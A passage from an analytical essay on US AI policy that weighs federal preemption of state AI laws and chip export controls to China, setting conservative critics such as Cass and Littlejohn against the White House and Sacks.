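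Supporters of preemption can reply that the harm is still to come. The R Street Institute forecasts that "compounding" mandates "threaten" to create a costly situation. That forecast is more plausible for laws like Colorado's, which covered ordinary businesses using software to hire or lend, than for safety laws aimed at a handful of rich laboratories. The companies most affected may also be ones that never start, which would barely show up in any data.

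American Compass has published no estimate of its own. Littlejohn's distinction between a model's capabilities and its interface is a partial answer, but a law on interfaces would immediately affect a start-up whose only product is a companion chatbot. Littlejohn would presumably accept that, because he thinks too many people in the country already build such products.

### Whether preemption should wait for a federal law

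In its December 2025 order, the White House promised to work with Congress on a national standard, but said that until one exists, "it is imperative that my Administration takes action" against the most onerous state laws, as quoted by Axios. The reasoning is that Congress may take years, and companies would meanwhile build their products around rules that a later federal law would discard.

The objection is that people would have no protection in the meantime. Removing a state law, even a clumsy one, leaves the original problem in place, and companies that already have the freedom they wanted have less reason to help Congress pass anything. This argument would fit American Compass's doubts about unguided markets, but the group has not made it, at least in print. Littlejohn comes closest when he criticizes how little government requires of AI companies, although his remedies are mostly federal.

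The March recommendations narrowed this dispute but did not settle it. They offer a federal substitute for state laws on child safety, but very little on discrimination or advanced models. The Senate draft offers a much fuller substitute. Sacks's rejection of an approval regime suggests that a single national rule would not satisfy him unless it was also light. He could fairly answer that he never promised to support every uniform rule, however strict.

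### China and the export of chips

American Compass agrees with Sacks that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI. It disagrees sharply about chips, and has said so as an organization. Its autumn 2025 paper *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, also known as *Stop Selling the Rope*, calls for a ban on all sales to China of advanced AI chips and the advanced equipment for making them. The ban would cover remote access to the chips as well as shipments. The paper also recommends more money for enforcement, technology that reports a chip's location, and a secure channel for whistleblowers. If allies kept selling chipmaking equipment to China, Washington would use its power over foreign products that contain American technology to stop them.

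The argument rests on a large gap in computing power. By the paper's figures, Huawei was making about 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, while American manufacturers were making the equivalent of about 18 million of the better Ascend model. China would therefore gain far more from buying American chips than from waiting for its own. Those sales would also hurt American customers, because manufacturers could not meet existing demand.

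Sacks has taken the other side. Freifeld reports in *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* that when the House considered a bill to tighten control over chip exports, its Republican sponsor, Brian Mast, replied to a comment from Sacks, "You can advise him to sell H200 chips to China if you want". Mast said he advised Trump to do the opposite. The H200 is a powerful Nvidia chip but not its best, and Mast praised Trump for keeping the newer Blackwell chips out of China.

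Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) sets out the case for sales more fully. It argues that a ban gives Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own chips, while sales keep American suppliers at the centre of the world market. American Compass calls this the "addiction thesis" and says the same approach was tried in telecommunications and solar panels, where China took the technology and then replaced the supplier. In its view, Beijing wants independence for strategic reasons and will pursue it whether or not Nvidia's chips are for sale, so imports would only help China until its own chips are ready. That history is a serious warning, but it does not quite show that a ban leaves the speed of China's own chip development unchanged, which is what Brookings disputes.

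Cass made the argument to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 January 2026. He opened with a statement that denying adversaries advanced computing power was a matter of national security, then revealed that he had copied it word for word from the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. He said the government had "inexplicably reversed course" by preparing to license H200 sales. He blamed business executives, Nvidia's Jensen Huang above all, and urged Congress to intervene by passing Mast's bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act. The committee approved the bill a week later (House Select Committee on China, *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology*, 2026).

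Cass's main evidence in *Trump's reversal on AI chips is a historic blunder*, an article for the Washington Post, is that America's share of the world's AI computing power rose from 51 to 74 per cent after the first export controls in October 2022, while China's fell from 33 to 14. The figures are consistent with his claim that the controls worked, but American companies were also spending enormous sums on data centres in those years, which would have raised America's share under any export policy.

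A former National Security Council official also found the policy confusing. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026) argued in June that export controls were essential and that policy on advanced chips had become less clear.

The chip dispute weakens the China argument against state laws. If computing power decides the race, as Cass believes, licensing a large shipment of H200s could matter far more than a state's disclosure rule. Cass did not mention state laws in his testimony, so this comparison is an inference from it. The dispute does not refute the case for light regulation at home, because a government can consistently keep chips from China and leave American developers alone, which is roughly what the Action Plan proposed.

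### Whose interests a single standard serves

The White House argues that a national standard would help small companies first, and then everyone who benefits from American leadership in AI. Large companies can afford to comply with fifty sets of state rules, and might profit if the expense kept rivals out.

Yet the March recommendations would also help the largest developers. State laws on the development of advanced models mainly regulate those companies, and protection from penalties for other people's misuse is most valuable to the companies with the most users. Carson alleges that venture capitalists invented the constitutional theory behind the order. Even if he is right, a court would have to judge the theory on its merits.

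Speaking about chips, Cass told the House committee that "the people's representatives, not multinational corporations" set national policy. The principle could apply just as well to a preemption law that the industry wanted, and Littlejohn's distrust of the attention economy would also be a reason to be wary of such a law. Cass's principle would also apply to the order, which the president issued after Congress had declined to act. Neither man appears to have said so in public.

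### Two state laws compared

We can only infer from the texts how two state laws would fare: Colorado's original law on algorithmic discrimination, and a hypothetical law requiring chatbot companies to verify each user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor can sign up.

The House version of the moratorium would have stopped the state from enforcing either law for ten years, because both single out AI. Colorado's ordinary civil rights laws would have survived the later versions. The chatbot law would have had a better chance under the last Senate text, which exempted laws on certain subjects, including child online safety, if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

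Colorado's law would probably be overridden under the White House framework. Employers may lawfully screen job applicants without AI, so a law that adds paperwork when they use AI looks like one of the burdens the White House wants to remove. Colorado could reply that it was protecting consumers, which the framework still allows states to do. The outcome would depend on how Congress turned a few lines of recommendation into a statute.

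It is less clear whether the framework would protect the chatbot law. The White House's section on children protects "generally applicable" laws, such as bans on sexual abuse material, and a law written only for chatbots may not qualify. Steptoe's summary of the framework as preserving child safety laws is broader than that wording. If Congress adopted parental attestation as the national rule, a company could argue that a state demanding stronger proof of age imposed an undue burden.

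Littlejohn objects to Colorado's law because of what it requires of companies, and he would welcome the chatbot law on the same basis. He would have little reason to object if Congress replaced the chatbot law with an equally strong federal one. But a federal rule that let a child click through a box marked "parent" would not meet his standard, since he has already criticised companies for taking children's word about their age.

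### Common ground, and Vance

On these two laws, Littlejohn and the White House want similar things. Both object to rules they think write progressive ideology into software, and both say children need protection from AI products. They differ mainly on how strong that protection should be and how much to trust companies to provide it.

This overlap makes a bargain possible. Some pro-family conservatives would accept preemption in exchange for age verification, similar to the compromise The Daily Signal described in the summer of 2026. The bargain's value to them would depend on whether states could still add stricter rules and whether companies had to check users' ages or could just ask for them.

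Vance is American Compass's most powerful ally and shares its views on trade and industry, but he has defended preemption. On this question he is closer to Sacks than to the populists who fought the moratorium. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, he had already warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and said that AI must remain free of ideological bias.
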